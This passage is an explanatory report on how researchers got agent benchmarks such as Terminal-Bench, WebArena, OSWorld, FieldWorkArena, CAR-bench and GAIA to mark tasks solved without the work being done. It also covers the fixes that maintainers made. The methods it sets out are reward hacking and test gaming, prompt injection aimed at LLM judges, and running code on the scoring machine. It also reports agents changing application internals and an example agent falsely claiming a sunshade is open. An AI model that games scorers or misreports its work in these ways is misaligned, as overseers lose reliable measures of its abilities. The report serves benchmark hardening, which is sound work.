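Version 2.1 came out on 6 May, six days before the May paper, and mostly fixed faults that had made tasks too hard. Terminal-Bench (2026) lists repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine relied on outside software or services that had since changed, and eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. For example, one task called for a query in one database language, but its tests required another.

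In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on the old and new versions. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed. According to Harbor's catalogue entry for version 2.1, some of the changes made tasks more resistant to reward hacking. The changes didn't move the tests out of the agent's container, and Harbor had no setting for that yet.

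On 15 May, Harbor (2026) introduced an option to run the tests in a second, separate environment, which receives only the files that task designers choose to copy from the agent's environment. The developers gave three reasons: the tests may need different software or computing resources from the agent, designers can install the testing software in advance to avoid failed downloads, and the separation adds a security boundary. The drawback, which the Windows XP task illustrates, is that the tests can no longer inspect running programs, so the agent has to save everything the tests need as files.

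The setting is optional, but Terminal-Bench 3.0 adopted it. When the agent finishes, the harness downloads the files that make up its result, keeps a record of them and uploads them to a container reserved for the tests. Terminal-Bench's developers say this prevents many kinds of reward hacking and lets them rescore old runs after correcting a test. The Berkeley exploit would fail here because the altered download program would stay in the agent's container. Wang and colleagues had recommended much the same solution after their own repairs within the shared container left 228 of 241 tasks open to a new exploit.

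Neither announcement mentions the Berkeley team. Harbor's new setting came out three days after the May paper and probably took longer than that to build. The April report could have prompted it, but so could the maintainers' own experience of removing leaderboard entries for cheating. Bercovich had been arguing that a benchmark must withstand gaming even if the models tested on it "play by the book", and had automated a check in which an agent tries to cheat on each newly proposed task. The review process for version 3.0 includes runs by an agent that tries to cheat.

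Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks, removed eight and limited agents to eight hours on every task. Two of the removed tasks had solutions publicly available online. The Terminal-Bench announcement doesn't mention the separate container, and the new version added no tasks. Under a new numbering system, the maintainers raise the middle number when they change the scoring, for example to stop a reward hack. They can then rescore stored results without rerunning the agents. Terminal-Bench's current instructions call for version 4.1.0, so the scoring has presumably changed at least once since August.

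The older versions are still in use. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard has a September entry of 87.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score at the launch of version 3.0 was 34.4%, but the difference is little evidence of the new container's effect, because the version 3.0 tasks are different and much harder. The 87.4% also doesn't show whether the model cheated, since an agent could solve the tasks it is able to and use an exploit only for the rest.

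A separate container also doesn't prevent every exploit. In version 3.0, agents hand over files that include source code, patches and finished programs, and testing a program usually means running it. If the tests run it in their own container without further protection, the agent's code runs next to the tests, as it did on SWE-bench. The separation is much stronger for files the tests only have to read, such as a spreadsheet or a musical score. Agents also still have internet access and could look up solutions. The developers tell them not to, and report that this instruction works surprisingly well.

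## WebArena: reference answers the agent's browser could open

On Terminal-Bench, agents had a command line and usually administrator rights, so they could replace the programs that ran the tests. WebArena gives them only a web browser. In May, Wang and colleagues still got the harness to mark all 812 tasks as solved, mainly because the browser could open the files containing the answers. The April report gave a score of about 100%, but Buntz doesn't explain how the team reached it, so the mechanisms described here come from the May paper.

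### The tasks and how the harness scores them

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), a team at Carnegie Mellon University, built *WebArena* to test agents on realistic websites without the unpredictability of the live web. They set up an online shop with about 90,000 products, an administration site for shop owners, a discussion forum and a site where programmers share code. They also added a map and an offline copy of Wikipedia. Each website runs in its own container, so a tester can restore it after an agent changes it. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates with different details filled in. The best agent in 2023, based on GPT-4, solved 14.41% of the tasks, while computer science students solved 78.24% of a sample.

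Zhou and colleagues checked the outcome rather than the agent's clicks, and the method depends on the task.

If the agent has to find something out, such as which customer has cancelled the most orders, the scorer compares the text of its reply with a reference answer. A strict check requires an exact match, while a looser one requires only that the reply contain certain words, such as a customer's name and email address. Some answers, such as a travel time of 2 hours and 58 minutes, can be written in too many ways for either check, so an LLM judge decides whether the reply means the same as the reference answer.

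If the agent has to reach a particular page, such as the list of code changes assigned to the user, the scorer checks the page's address. If it has to change something, the scorer inspects the result. In one task, the agent has to post a question about whether the user needs a car in New York. The scorer opens the latest post and checks that it is in the right forum and contains the right words.

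A few tasks are deliberately impossible. For instance, the shop doesn't publish a contact number, so an agent asked for one should reply "N/A".

Wang and colleagues count 335 tasks that the harness scores by text matching alone. Scoring the other 477 involves a page address, page content or both.

### Answers on the same machine as the browser

The harness has a file for each task with what the scorer needs, such as the reference answer, the correct page address or the words that should appear on a page. These files were on the same machine as the agent's browser.

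A browser can open files on the computer it runs on as well as web pages. WebArena lets agents enter addresses, which helps them move between sites, but the harness didn't limit those addresses to the benchmark's websites. The May script began each task by opening that task's file in the browser. It could then repeat the reference answer or go straight to the correct page.

The websites ran in containers, but nothing stopped the browser from opening the scorer's files. The exploits on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench falsified test results, but on WebArena the scorer could work as intended, because the agent's reply matched the reference answer. A better comparison method wouldn't help against an agent that submits the exact answer. The harness has to keep the answers where the browser can't open them, which the Berkeley team tried to do in its own repair.

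*Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on an agent that operates computers, corrected 71 WebArena tasks with wrong labels. In one, the reference answer was 24 orders but the true number was 21, so an agent that read the answer from the file would pass, while one that counted correctly would fail.

*WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 tasks that three leading agents had all failed. About 134 of them, or a fifth of the 684 tasks those agents had attempted, had annotation errors or faulty scoring. The researchers concluded that these errors would cap scores at around 80%. A score close to 100% on the original WebArena is therefore suspicious in itself.

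### A list of guesses that counts as an answer

Suppose the task is to find how many orders a customer cancelled in March, and the reference answer is "4". The looser text check accepts "4" and "The customer cancelled 4 orders". It also accepts "1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6", because it only tests whether the right word appears in the answer.

An agent could answer every question with the same long list without visiting any pages. It would score whenever the list included the correct answer, which is likely for small numbers and yes-or-no questions but would rarely happen for something as specific as a customer's email address.

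The check is loose because agents tend to reply in full sentences, and Zhou and colleagues wanted to give credit for the key facts regardless of the wording. *Surfer 2* counts 176 tasks that use the looser check and 45 that use the strict one.

According to Wang and colleagues, even the strict check often accepted a reply that merely contained the answer. This is hard to reconcile with *Surfer 2*, which describes the strict check as a literal comparison that fails answers over irrelevant differences. The two teams may have used different versions of the harness.

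Nine months before the April report, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent could pass the looser check by listing a website's contents. They estimated that loose matching and an unreliable judge inflated WebArena results by 1.4–5.2%. The May exploit didn't need the looser check on tasks where the agent had already read the answer.

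### A judge that can't tell the answer from its instructions

The judge receives its instructions and the agent's answer as one piece of text. The text begins with an instruction to help a teacher grade a student, followed by the question, the reference answer, the student's answer and a request for a verdict. The agent gets credit only if the verdict is "correct".

The harness inserted the agent's answer unchanged, with nothing to show where the answer ended and the instructions resumed. An agent could therefore use prompt injection, writing text that looked like part of the instructions, such as a statement that the grading rules require this answer to pass.

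Zhou and colleagues tested the judge, and it agreed with their own verdict on 39 of 40 answers. It also made no mistakes recognising 900 dates and 900 durations written in different formats. But the wrong answers they used in the format test were random, so the test didn't cover answers written to influence the judge.

The judge could also make mistakes without being manipulated. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an agent had to work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes, but the judge accepted figures from the agent that added up to 53. The judge also accepted empty replies on impossible tasks, so an agent could score on those tasks by doing nothing.

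Wang and colleagues give an example of a manipulative answer but don't report how often such answers succeed.

### How much of the 100% holds up

The May script did some things that an agent with only a browser could do, and others that it couldn't.

| What the scorer checks | How the May script passed | Could an agent do this in a normal run? |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | Read the reference answer and repeated it | Yes, if it can find the file |
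| Page address | Read the correct address and went there | Yes, if it can find the file |
| Page content | Used a substitute website that returned the required content | Not with a browser alone |
| Meaning of the reply (LLM judge) | Answered the judge's calls itself | No, but it could give the judge the reference answer |

The script received the judge's calls only because they went to the same address as the calls to the agent's model. A company testing its own model could intercept the judge's calls on its server, but under the team's rules that would be cheating by the tester.

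Wang and colleagues don't say how many tasks this affects. Zhou and colleagues counted 82 tasks that needed the judge in 2023, but the number may have grown since. The 335 text-only tasks seem to include the judged ones, and *Surfer 2* counts 221 tasks with the other two text checks, which would leave 114 for the judge. The calls therefore affect roughly 10% to 14% of the benchmark.

The script would probably still have passed most of these tasks without the intercepted calls. The judge compares the agent's reply with the reference answer, so a working judge should accept an answer copied word for word from the file. The team didn't test this, so the objection weakens the evidence for these tasks, but it weakens the conclusion less.

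The substitute website is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues mention it in a single line and don't explain who set it up or how an agent could have done so. In a normal run, the scorer inspects the benchmark's own websites, and an agent can't replace them by clicking and typing. The agent could learn from the file which words the scorer will check for in the post about cars in New York, but it would still have to write a post with those words in the right forum, which is most of the task.

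The team attributes its success on all 812 tasks to the readable answers. That explains success on tasks that check a reply or a page address, but not on tasks that check changes to a website. If the judge accepts copied answers, an agent could pass at least the 335 text-only tasks, or 41% of the benchmark, without solving them. It could also pass the tasks that check only a page address, but the paper doesn't give the number of these among the other 477.

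Even for these tasks, the agent has to find the right file. The script went directly to the file's full location, which includes the task number. The instructions Zhou and colleagues gave their agents included the goal, the current page, the open tabs and the previous action, but not the task number or the harness's location. An agent might find the file by searching, but the May paper doesn't show one doing so.

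### Revised versions

WebArena's developers do not appear to have replied publicly to the Berkeley findings. The software company ServiceNow had already released a substantially revised version of the benchmark in 2025. The accompanying paper, *WebArena Verified*, describes an audit of all 812 tasks. The revision clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected faulty checks. On the one agent tested, it reduced the number of correct results marked as failures by about 11%.

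The revision deals with two of the three faults. The new scorer compares answers by type, such as a number with a number, instead of searching for a word in a sentence. It also no longer uses an LLM judge, which an agent could manipulate. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains that the developers reworded tasks and specified answer formats so that software could check replies exactly.

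These changes wouldn't stop an agent from copying a reference answer it had read. The paper's abstract doesn't mention the browser's access to local files. But according to ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*, the new harness can score a run from a recording of the browser's network traffic, without the websites running, so a tester could keep the answers on a different computer and score the run there afterwards.

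*Environment Maps*, a March 2026 paper on helping agents navigate software, reports that checks in the original style passed some tasks despite formatting errors and invented information. The stricter, revised version caught such errors, and the paper's results use that version.

Scoring from network traffic can penalise agents that do the job without clicking through the website. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents an agent that sends its requests to a website directly, so its actions don't appear in the browser's traffic. For tasks that WebArena originally scored by reply or page content, the researchers used the revised instructions but kept the original checks so that the agent could get credit for finished work.

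Both versions were still in use in autumn 2026. *Web$hell* (2026) ran 789 tasks with the revised scorer, leaving out 23 because the researchers couldn't download the Wikipedia data. In the same month, *Secure-CUA* (2026) used 400 of the original tasks with their original checks. Readers comparing two WebArena scores therefore need to know which scorer each team used.

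## OSWorld: a scorer that relied on the agent's own desktop

OSWorld has a safer layout than WebArena, which kept its reference answers on the same machine as the agent's browser. In OSWorld, the agent works inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the scorer runs outside it on the real one. But the scorer took most of its evidence from inside the virtual machine, where the agent could change almost anything. In April the score was 73%, the lowest of the eight benchmarks. In May, Wang and colleagues got the harness to mark all 369 tasks as solved without doing any of them.

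### From the desktop to the score

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on ordinary computer work. The agent works in a Linux virtual machine with real programs, including the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, an email program and an image editor. It sees screenshots, a text description of the screen, or both, and replies with mouse and keyboard actions. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours preparing the tasks, many of which came from forums and tutorials. People took a median of about two minutes per task. Students new to the software completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best agent in 2024 completed 12.24%.

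In one task, the agent must delete Amazon's cookies from the browser. The harness starts the virtual machine from a saved state and opens the programs the task needs. The agent works until it declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. The harness then copies the browser's cookie records to the real computer, where a scoring script checks whether any from Amazon remain. For other tasks, the scorer compares a finished spreadsheet with a reference copy, or runs a command in the virtual machine and reads the output. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 scoring functions because no single check suits both a spreadsheet and a browser setting.

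Some sources count 361 tasks because eight of the 369 involve Google Drive and often fail during set-up. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, says on its *OSWorld* website that testers may leave those eight out. The May result covers all 369.

### Evidence from a machine the agent controlled

The scoring scripts run outside the virtual machine, so an agent can't simply overwrite them, as the Berkeley team's submission overwrote the results reader on SWE-bench Pro. But for about 300 tasks, by Wang and colleagues' count, the scripts relied on data from the agent's machine. The agent could leave the expected traces there without doing the work that normally produces them.

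If the scorer checks a setting by running a command in the virtual machine, an agent that has replaced the program that handles the command can return the expected output without changing the setting. An agent could also create a file that contains only the details the scorer checks, which may be very few. Epoch AI, which reviewed every OSWorld task, describes one in which the user finds a spreadsheet's cells too big and wants to zoom out a little. The scorer checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent passes even if it shrinks the sheet to an impractical 10%.

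In some tasks the expected value also seems to have come from the virtual machine, since the team's fix gives no marks for tasks set up that way. If so, an agent could have influenced both of the values being compared.

Real work is harder to distinguish from faking when the user wants a file. Someone who asks an agent to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet probably doesn't care whether it clicks on each cell or writes a short program. Epoch AI estimates that agents can do about 15% of OSWorld's tasks from the command line alone and can replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. OSWorld gives full marks for work done this way, which is reasonable for a benchmark that scores results. An agent exploits the benchmark when it produces only what the scorer checks, or gets the finished file from somewhere else.

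To do that, the agent has to know what the scorer looks for. The auditor that designed the May exploit could read this in the harness's source code, but an agent in a normal run sees only the instruction and the screen. The agent can often get a good idea of the expected result from the instruction, but Wang and colleagues don't explain how it would learn the rest.

An agent could download the finished file for a task, because the virtual machines are online and the reference files are public. Epoch AI knew of no case of this, and the May exploit, as Wang and colleagues describe it, didn't work this way. As on WebArena, copying the reference answers would also reproduce their mistakes. For a calculation on a table of prices, the reference answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI's reviewers got 25.27.

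### A mark for giving up

Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks are deliberately impossible. Xie and colleagues included requests from real users for features that the software had dropped or never had. A good assistant should recognise such a request instead of pretending to carry it out, so OSWorld gives agents an action for declaring a task impossible and credit for using it correctly.

The scorer checked only that this declaration was the agent's last action. The agent didn't have to give a reason or even look at the software first. An agent that immediately gave up on every task would therefore have scored 30 out of 369, or about 8%. That is higher than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and screen input that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024.

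By 2026 the best agents scored far above 8%, but the fault could still help them. An agent that is stuck loses nothing by declaring the task impossible, because an unfinished task earns no marks. Some of its marks for impossible tasks may therefore come from failed attempts rather than a correct judgement about the software.

The scorer could also mark correct solutions as failures. The maintainers reported in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (July 2025) that they had wrongly labelled some tasks impossible because they hadn't thought of a solution. One task was to change the background of a code editor, which the editor's own settings didn't allow but an add-on did. Because the task was labelled impossible, the scorer gave credit to an agent that gave up and none to an agent that found the add-on.

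### A reply that the scoring machine ran as code

One task concerns the applications pinned to the desktop's launcher. The scorer requested the list from the virtual machine as text, then ran that text as program code to turn it back into a list. The agent controlled the setting that the text came from, so it could put its own code there and the scoring machine would run it.

Although this fault is in a single task, code run on the scoring machine could change the results of other tasks, whereas a fabricated file earns the mark for only one. The code could also reach anything else the tester keeps on that computer. Xie and colleagues chose virtual machines partly to stop agents from damaging the real computer, and this fault bypassed that protection. Scorers in several other benchmarks from the May paper also ran agents' text as code.

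This fault is easier to repair than the scorer's reliance on the agent's machine. The scorer only has to read the reply as data and reject anything that isn't a list of applications. The reliance can't be removed entirely, because a benchmark of desktop use has to inspect the desktop at some point.

### From 73% to 369 of 369

Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 369 marks in May came from each fault. Agents could fabricate evidence on about 300 tasks and pass 30 by giving up, so the remaining 40 or so probably depended on running code on the scoring machine. The result for those tasks is less general than for the rest because it depends on how the tester sets up the run. If separate computers score the tasks, taking over one may not affect the others.

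Buntz gives the April score without explaining it, and Wang and colleagues don't mention it when they describe the May exploit. If every successful task earned a full mark, 73% is about 269 tasks, fewer than the 300 or so on which an agent could fabricate evidence. This suggests that the April exploit didn't use every weakness the team later found. The benchmark may also have changed between April and May, since its maintainers keep revising it. Epoch AI found that they had altered about 10% of the task instructions after a major update in July 2025.

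If the harness was much the same in both months, the 100 tasks that the April exploit missed, about a quarter of OSWorld, were no safer than the others. A hack rate is therefore best read as a minimum that depends on the auditor's effort and ability. Similarly, the 603 AgentBench tasks on which the May exploit failed may be secure, or the auditor may have missed a way to exploit them.

This reading assumes that the exploit does only what an agent could do in a normal run, which wasn't always the case on WebArena.

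The April score would also have been unlikely to stand out on a leaderboard. It was almost the same as the 72.36% students had achieved, and lower than the 83.5% reported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 by June.

### What the maintainers have changed

The July 2025 update came nine months before the April report and dealt mainly with other problems. According to XLANG Lab, about ten people spent two months working through more than 300 reported faults. Some websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some scorers rejected correct work. To keep scores comparable, the maintainers mostly changed the scoring functions rather than the tasks. They also made several checks more lenient, for example by ignoring small visual differences between documents. These changes made scoring fairer to agents that did the tasks, but didn't stop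 an agent from fabricating the evidence.

The update introduced a leaderboard that offers more protection. For a verified entry, the maintainers run the agent themselves, so developers cannot tamper with the harness before a run. The maintainers also publish records of the runs, which outsiders can check for fabricated evidence.

The Berkeley team wrote repairs for the original OSWorld but didn't say whether XLANG Lab had adopted them.

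In June 2026 the maintainers released a separate, much harder benchmark, which Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *OSWorld 2.0*. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expenses claim using receipts, bank records and an old report, and a new email may change the requirements halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks.

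The new benchmark apparently no longer gives credit for giving up, since its designers removed any task that remained infeasible. Six tasks instead test whether the agent asks a simulated user for missing information.

OSWorld 2.0 also takes some of its evidence from 31 websites that the designers host themselves, such as an email service and a bank. The scorer reads the sites' stored records at the end of a run. For desktop programs, it still examines the files and settings the agent leaves behind. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent must pass all of them to complete it. An agent would therefore have to fabricate much more evidence than before, but the scorer still depends partly on a machine the agent controls.

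Before the release, the designers looked for ways to earn marks without doing what the user asked. They reviewed the tasks by hand, had coding agents write tests that tried to cheat, and read the records of trial runs. In one example they give, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and an agent could get credit for a driving route if the scorer checked only the places along the way. This is close to the audit that the Berkeley team recommends. The paper doesn't cite the team's work, but it thanks team member Dawn Song for feedback, so it is unclear whether the April report had any influence.

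OSWorld 2.0 also introduces a potential weakness by having an LLM judge decide 11.53% of the total score, mainly where software can't easily assess the result, such as the quality of an edited image. In a trial, the chosen judge agreed with human reviewers on 98.5% of the checks. But the trial mostly used work from ordinary agent runs, so it is weak evidence of how the judge would handle text written to manipulate it.

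Yuan and colleagues also examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents read hidden application data in about 14% of the runs and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. Some of the bypasses were harmless-looking shortcuts, such as forcing a program to close, so these figures aren't hack rates. But in seven runs an agent directly changed an application's internal data, which is the kind of access it would need to fabricate evidence. The designers warn that agents may learn to exploit the hosted websites over time.

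## FieldWorkArena, CAR-bench and GAIA: weak checks on the answer itself

Most of the exploits described so far relied on something the agent could read or change, such as a settings file, a download program or a folder of reference answers. On FieldWorkArena and CAR-bench, the agent only needed to be able to submit an answer, without access to the scorer or its surroundings. On GAIA, it also needed web access, which the questions require anyway.

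The May paper doesn't cover these three benchmarks, and Buntz doesn't explain their April scores. The best description of the faults is in *BenchProbe* (bettyguo, 2026), an outside developer's tool that searches benchmarks' code for the patterns the Berkeley team described. It describes each fault in a few words and cites the team as its source, so it isn't independent confirmation. Machine Herald (2026) has more detail but is even weaker evidence, because an AI model wrote the article.

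### FieldWorkArena: any reply earned full marks

*FieldWorkArena* (Takahashi, Moteki et al., 2025) tests whether agents can monitor real workplaces. The researchers, mostly from Fujitsu and Carnegie Mellon University, collected photos, videos and manuals from factories, warehouses and shops. An agent may have to say whether anyone in a picture lacks a safety vest, or how often a forklift came within two metres of a worker. In some tasks it must also file an incident report. The paper lists 886 tasks, compared with the newsletter's figure of 890 for April.

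In the scoring method the paper describes, an LLM judge receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's reply. It gives a correctness score of 1 if the reply is at least partly correct and 0 otherwise. For measurements, a second score depends on how close the agent came, and the final score is the average of the two. Suppose the true distance is 2 metres and the agent says 2.5. The error is 25%, which earns 0.5 for closeness, so an agent that the judge considers partly correct gets 0.75 overall. (For times, the printed formula gives more marks for bigger errors, presumably a misprint.)

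The check that the Berkeley team exploited confirmed only that the last message in the chat log came from the assistant. It did not compare the message's content with the reference answer. bettyguo calls it a "role-only validator", where a role is the label, such as "user" or "assistant", that records who sent each message. An agent could reply to every question with the same irrelevant sentence and get 100%.

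Takahashi and colleagues can't have used this check alone to get their own results. Their best model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.52, and people scored 0.74 on a sample of the tasks that involve extracting information from documents, images and video. A check that passes every reply would have given every model and person full marks. According to the paper, the harness runs the tasks and then passes the logs to a separate evaluation program. The faulty check may belong to the first stage, in which case a tester who also ran the second would have got meaningful scores. Neither Buntz nor bettyguo says which stage produced the 100%.

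Comparing every reply with the reference answer would fix this fault, but the judge would still be lenient. Takahashi and colleagues found that their judge rarely rejected correct answers but often accepted wrong ones. They had loosened its instructions because an earlier version sometimes rejected long replies for being wordy even when they contained the right information.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) surveys the scorers of nine benchmarks and has a category for checks that test only the form of a submission. Under such a check, a well-presented but made-up answer can score as high as a correct one. FieldWorkArena's check was weaker than most of these because it didn't even require the reply to be well presented.

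### The test with an empty answer

Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers check for such faults before release by running an agent that gives an empty reply to every task. If the agent scores on any task, that task's scoring logic is faulty.

On FieldWorkArena, this would have required only a short script, with no language model. The designers would have expected a score of zero and gotten 100%. They wouldn't have had to suspect a particular weakness or think of a clever attack.

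The test depends on what "empty" means. If the agent sends no message, the last message in the log is still the user's question, and FieldWorkArena's check would correctly fail it. A blank message passes the check because the last message is then from the assistant. Both are worth trying, along with a fixed irrelevant sentence in case the harness rejects blank messages.

Designers also have to run the empty reply through the whole harness. Those who tested only the function that compares answers might have found that it worked correctly and missed that the harness never called it. Wang and colleagues separately advise designers to confirm that the harness calls its checking functions.

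An agent can benefit from such a fault without trying to cheat. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task on another benchmark, WildClawBench, in which an agent had to summarise a book chapter. The agent submitted an empty file and got full credit. The researchers found no sign that it had tried to exploit the scorer.

Some designers now build the test into their benchmarks. The judge for *ARE-bench* (2026), a November benchmark of research tasks, scores an empty submission for each task, which should get almost nothing. It also scores a fabricated submission that looks complete but contains false information, which should score clearly below real attempts. The second test is harder to pass and would be more useful for FieldWorkArena's intended judge, which may well reject a blank reply but still accept a confident wrong one.

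### CAR-bench: the judge was part of the conversation

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests agents as voice assistants in a car. The agent talks to a driver simulated by a second language model. It has 58 tools for things like navigation, charging and the windows, and must follow 19 policies. The April score covers only the "hallucination" tasks, where something the agent needs is missing.

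In an example from CAR-bench's website, the driver wants the sunroof half open. A policy requires the sunshade to be open first, but the designers have taken away the tool for opening it. The agent should say that it can't do this. Instead, it opens the sunroof and tells the driver that the sunshade is open too.

CAR-bench runs up to six checks on an ordinary task, and the agent must pass all of them. Software compares the car's final settings with the correct ones, looks for unwanted changes along the way and confirms that the agent looked up the information it needed. These three checks don't apply to hallucination tasks, because an impossible request has no correct final settings. According to the paper, the remaining checks are whether the agent used its tools validly, followed the policies and admitted that it couldn't do what the driver wanted. The website says the policy check doesn't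 apply either.

An agent that uses no tools can't make tool errors, so its result depends mainly on whether it admitted the limitation. The designers tell the simulated driver what they have removed, and the driver judges the agent's response. It then ends the conversation with a code word, hidden from the agent, that records either an honest admission or a fabrication. A second LLM judge checks seven of the 19 policies, and ordinary code checks the other 12.

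bettyguo lists the main fault as the insertion of the agent's text into a judge's prompt without protection, but doesn't say which judge. Under the published rules, an agent can't pass a hallucination task without a favourable verdict from the simulated driver, so the exploit presumably had to influence at least that one. Machine Herald says the exploit also skipped three of four parts of the score. This probably refers to the checks that CAR-bench itself leaves out for these tasks.

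The fault shows that good isolation isn't enough. *Policy as Code* (2026), a paper on an entry in a CAR-bench competition, explains that the benchmark's evaluator runs the agent's tools itself. An agent therefore can't fake a tool's output by replacing a program, as the Berkeley exploit did on Terminal-Bench. But the judge can't be isolated from the agent's messages, because it has to read them.

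CAR-bench's headline score is the average of three task types, so an agent that passed every hallucination task and failed everything else would score 33%. That would beat three of the 12 models in the paper, but not the best, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 58%.

### Why a judge can mistake an answer for its instructions

When an LLM judge gets the grading rules and the agent's answer as one unmarked text, as on WebArena, it can only tell them apart by their wording, and an agent can word its answer to sound like the rules. A student could try the same trick by ending an exam answer with a statement that the examiners have agreed to give everyone full marks, but a human examiner would know that the student wrote it and that students don't set the rules.

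The judge also relies on guidance about how to grade, so a false statement about the rules may influence it as much as a direct order. Developers train language models to prioritize some instructions over others, but this learned behavior can fail, and how often it fails depends on the model. Kirmayr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate the driver, partly because it was fast and cheap. Neither bettyguo nor Machine Herald says which judge model the Berkeley team's exploit targeted.

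Wang and colleagues recommend two defences. The first is to put the agent's words between clear markers that show the judge which part to assess. But the agent could write the same markers, so the harness must prevent that, and the judge may still follow an instruction that is clearly marked as the agent's.

The second defence is to filter out anything that reads like an instruction before the judge sees the text. A filter can miss unusual wording, and it can also remove things an honest agent needs to say. This would be a particular problem on CAR-bench, where one policy requires the agent to ask the driver for confirmation before it sends an email. The filter might remove "Please confirm" because it is an instruction, even though it is a legitimate request to the simulated driver.

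For the same reason, separation is difficult while one model both plays the driver and judges the agent. The driver is supposed to react to what the agent says, whereas a judge should only assess it. A different model could judge the finished conversation, with the agent's words clearly marked. Kirmayr and colleagues suggest adding checks or models to validate the simulated driver, though they were concerned about its accidental errors, not manipulation.

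The CAR-bench paper reports an audit for mistakes by the simulated driver, based on reading every failed run from five trials of GPT-5. The audit found 22 such errors in the hallucination tasks. Because it covered only failed runs, it couldn't have found cases in which the driver passed an agent that should have failed.

Fixed rules can back up a judge, as Wang and colleagues also advise. In the sunroof example, software could easily detect that the sunroof was open while the sunshade was closed. But that check wouldn't catch an agent that changed nothing in the car and only persuaded the judge.

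An empty answer wouldn't reveal this weakness, since it contains no instructions, but it might reveal a different one. bettyguo also lists CAR-bench among the benchmarks that accept empty responses and mentions a "zero-delta reward", which seems to mean credit for changing nothing. CAR-bench builds on the code of τ-bench, an older benchmark that had counted empty responses as successes. Under CAR-bench's published rules, a silent agent should fail the hallucination tasks because it hasn't admitted anything, so submitting empty answers would show whether the code follows those rules.

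### GAIA: short answers, some of them public

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious to answer. One asks how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial in 2018, according to a US government website, and the answer is 90. In the original tests, people answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15% correctly.

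Every GAIA question has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list. The scorer requires the agent's final answer to match the reference answer exactly, apart from some differences in format. There is no LLM judge to persuade, and an empty answer should score zero.

Mialon and colleagues published the answers to 166 questions so that developers could test their own agents, and withheld the other 300 answers for an official leaderboard. Researchers now usually say the public set has 165 questions. A score of 98% on that set would be about 162 correct answers.

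No reliable source explains how the Berkeley team reached about 98% on GAIA. Machine Herald says the exploit looked up the public answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and took advantage of a loose comparison that treated some different answers as the same. bettyguo also mentions the public answers, but the tool's summary of vulnerabilities lists GAIA only under weak answer matching.

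If both routes contributed to the score, most of it must have come from looking up the answers. A loose comparison helps an agent whose answer is already close, but not one that has to guess a figure such as the number of patients in a trial. The April result would then apply only to the public questions, not to the 300 with withheld answers.

Mialon and colleagues listed "non-gameability" among GAIA's strengths. They argued that the questions require too many different steps for an agent to succeed by brute force, and that the answers don't appear in plain text on the internet. Publishing some of the answers weakened the second argument for those questions. Mialon and colleagues recognised that a model might memorise answers, and pointed out that people could check its reasoning and write new questions. But the scorer checks only the final answer, so somebody has to check the reasoning separately.

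Testers can't cut off the internet for GAIA, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench Verified, because agents need the web to answer many of the questions. They could block the page with the answers, but copies may exist elsewhere. Withholding the answers is safer, and GAIA already does this for its official test set.

Many published results still come from the public set, which anyone can score without help from GAIA's maintainers. Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* leaderboard and *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (October 2026), a paper on coordinating several agents, both use it. Readers have to trust that the testers behind these results checked that no agent looked up the answers.

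### Responses since April

None of the three benchmarks' developers appear to have replied publicly to the Berkeley findings. A July 2026 archived copy of the FieldWorkArena website, Fujitsu's *FieldWorkArena* (2025), lists an August 2025 correction of ambiguous questions as its latest update. GAIA's leaderboard page describes the same split between public and private answers as the original paper.

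Kirmayr and colleagues presented CAR-bench at a conference in July. In their limitations section, they discuss errors by the simulated driver but not agents that try to manipulate it. The organisers also ran a competition with 30 hidden tasks. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), one team reports that its agent solved seven of the ten hidden hallucination tasks in all three attempts. Hiding the tasks gives little protection against an exploit that doesn't depend on the task, as with SWE-bench Pro's private tasks.

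## The classes of weakness and how common each is

The exploits described so far rely on a small number of design faults, which fall into the eight classes that BenchJack searches for. Wang and colleagues cite only five sources for the reward-hacking cases the classes are based on, and they acknowledge that new kinds of benchmark may have weaknesses outside them.

### The eight classes

The paper lists the classes without grouping them. They roughly concern what the agent can reach, how the scoring works, and where the results come from.

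| Group | Class | The fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment access | No isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can change things the scorer relies on | The download program on Terminal-Bench |
| Environment access | Answers within reach | The agent can open or download the reference answers | The answer files on WebArena |
| Environment access | Excessive permissions | The agent has rights or connections that its tasks don't require | Administrator rights on Terminal-Bench |
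| Grading | Agent text run as code | The scorer executes text that the agent wrote or could alter | The list of pinned applications on OSWorld |
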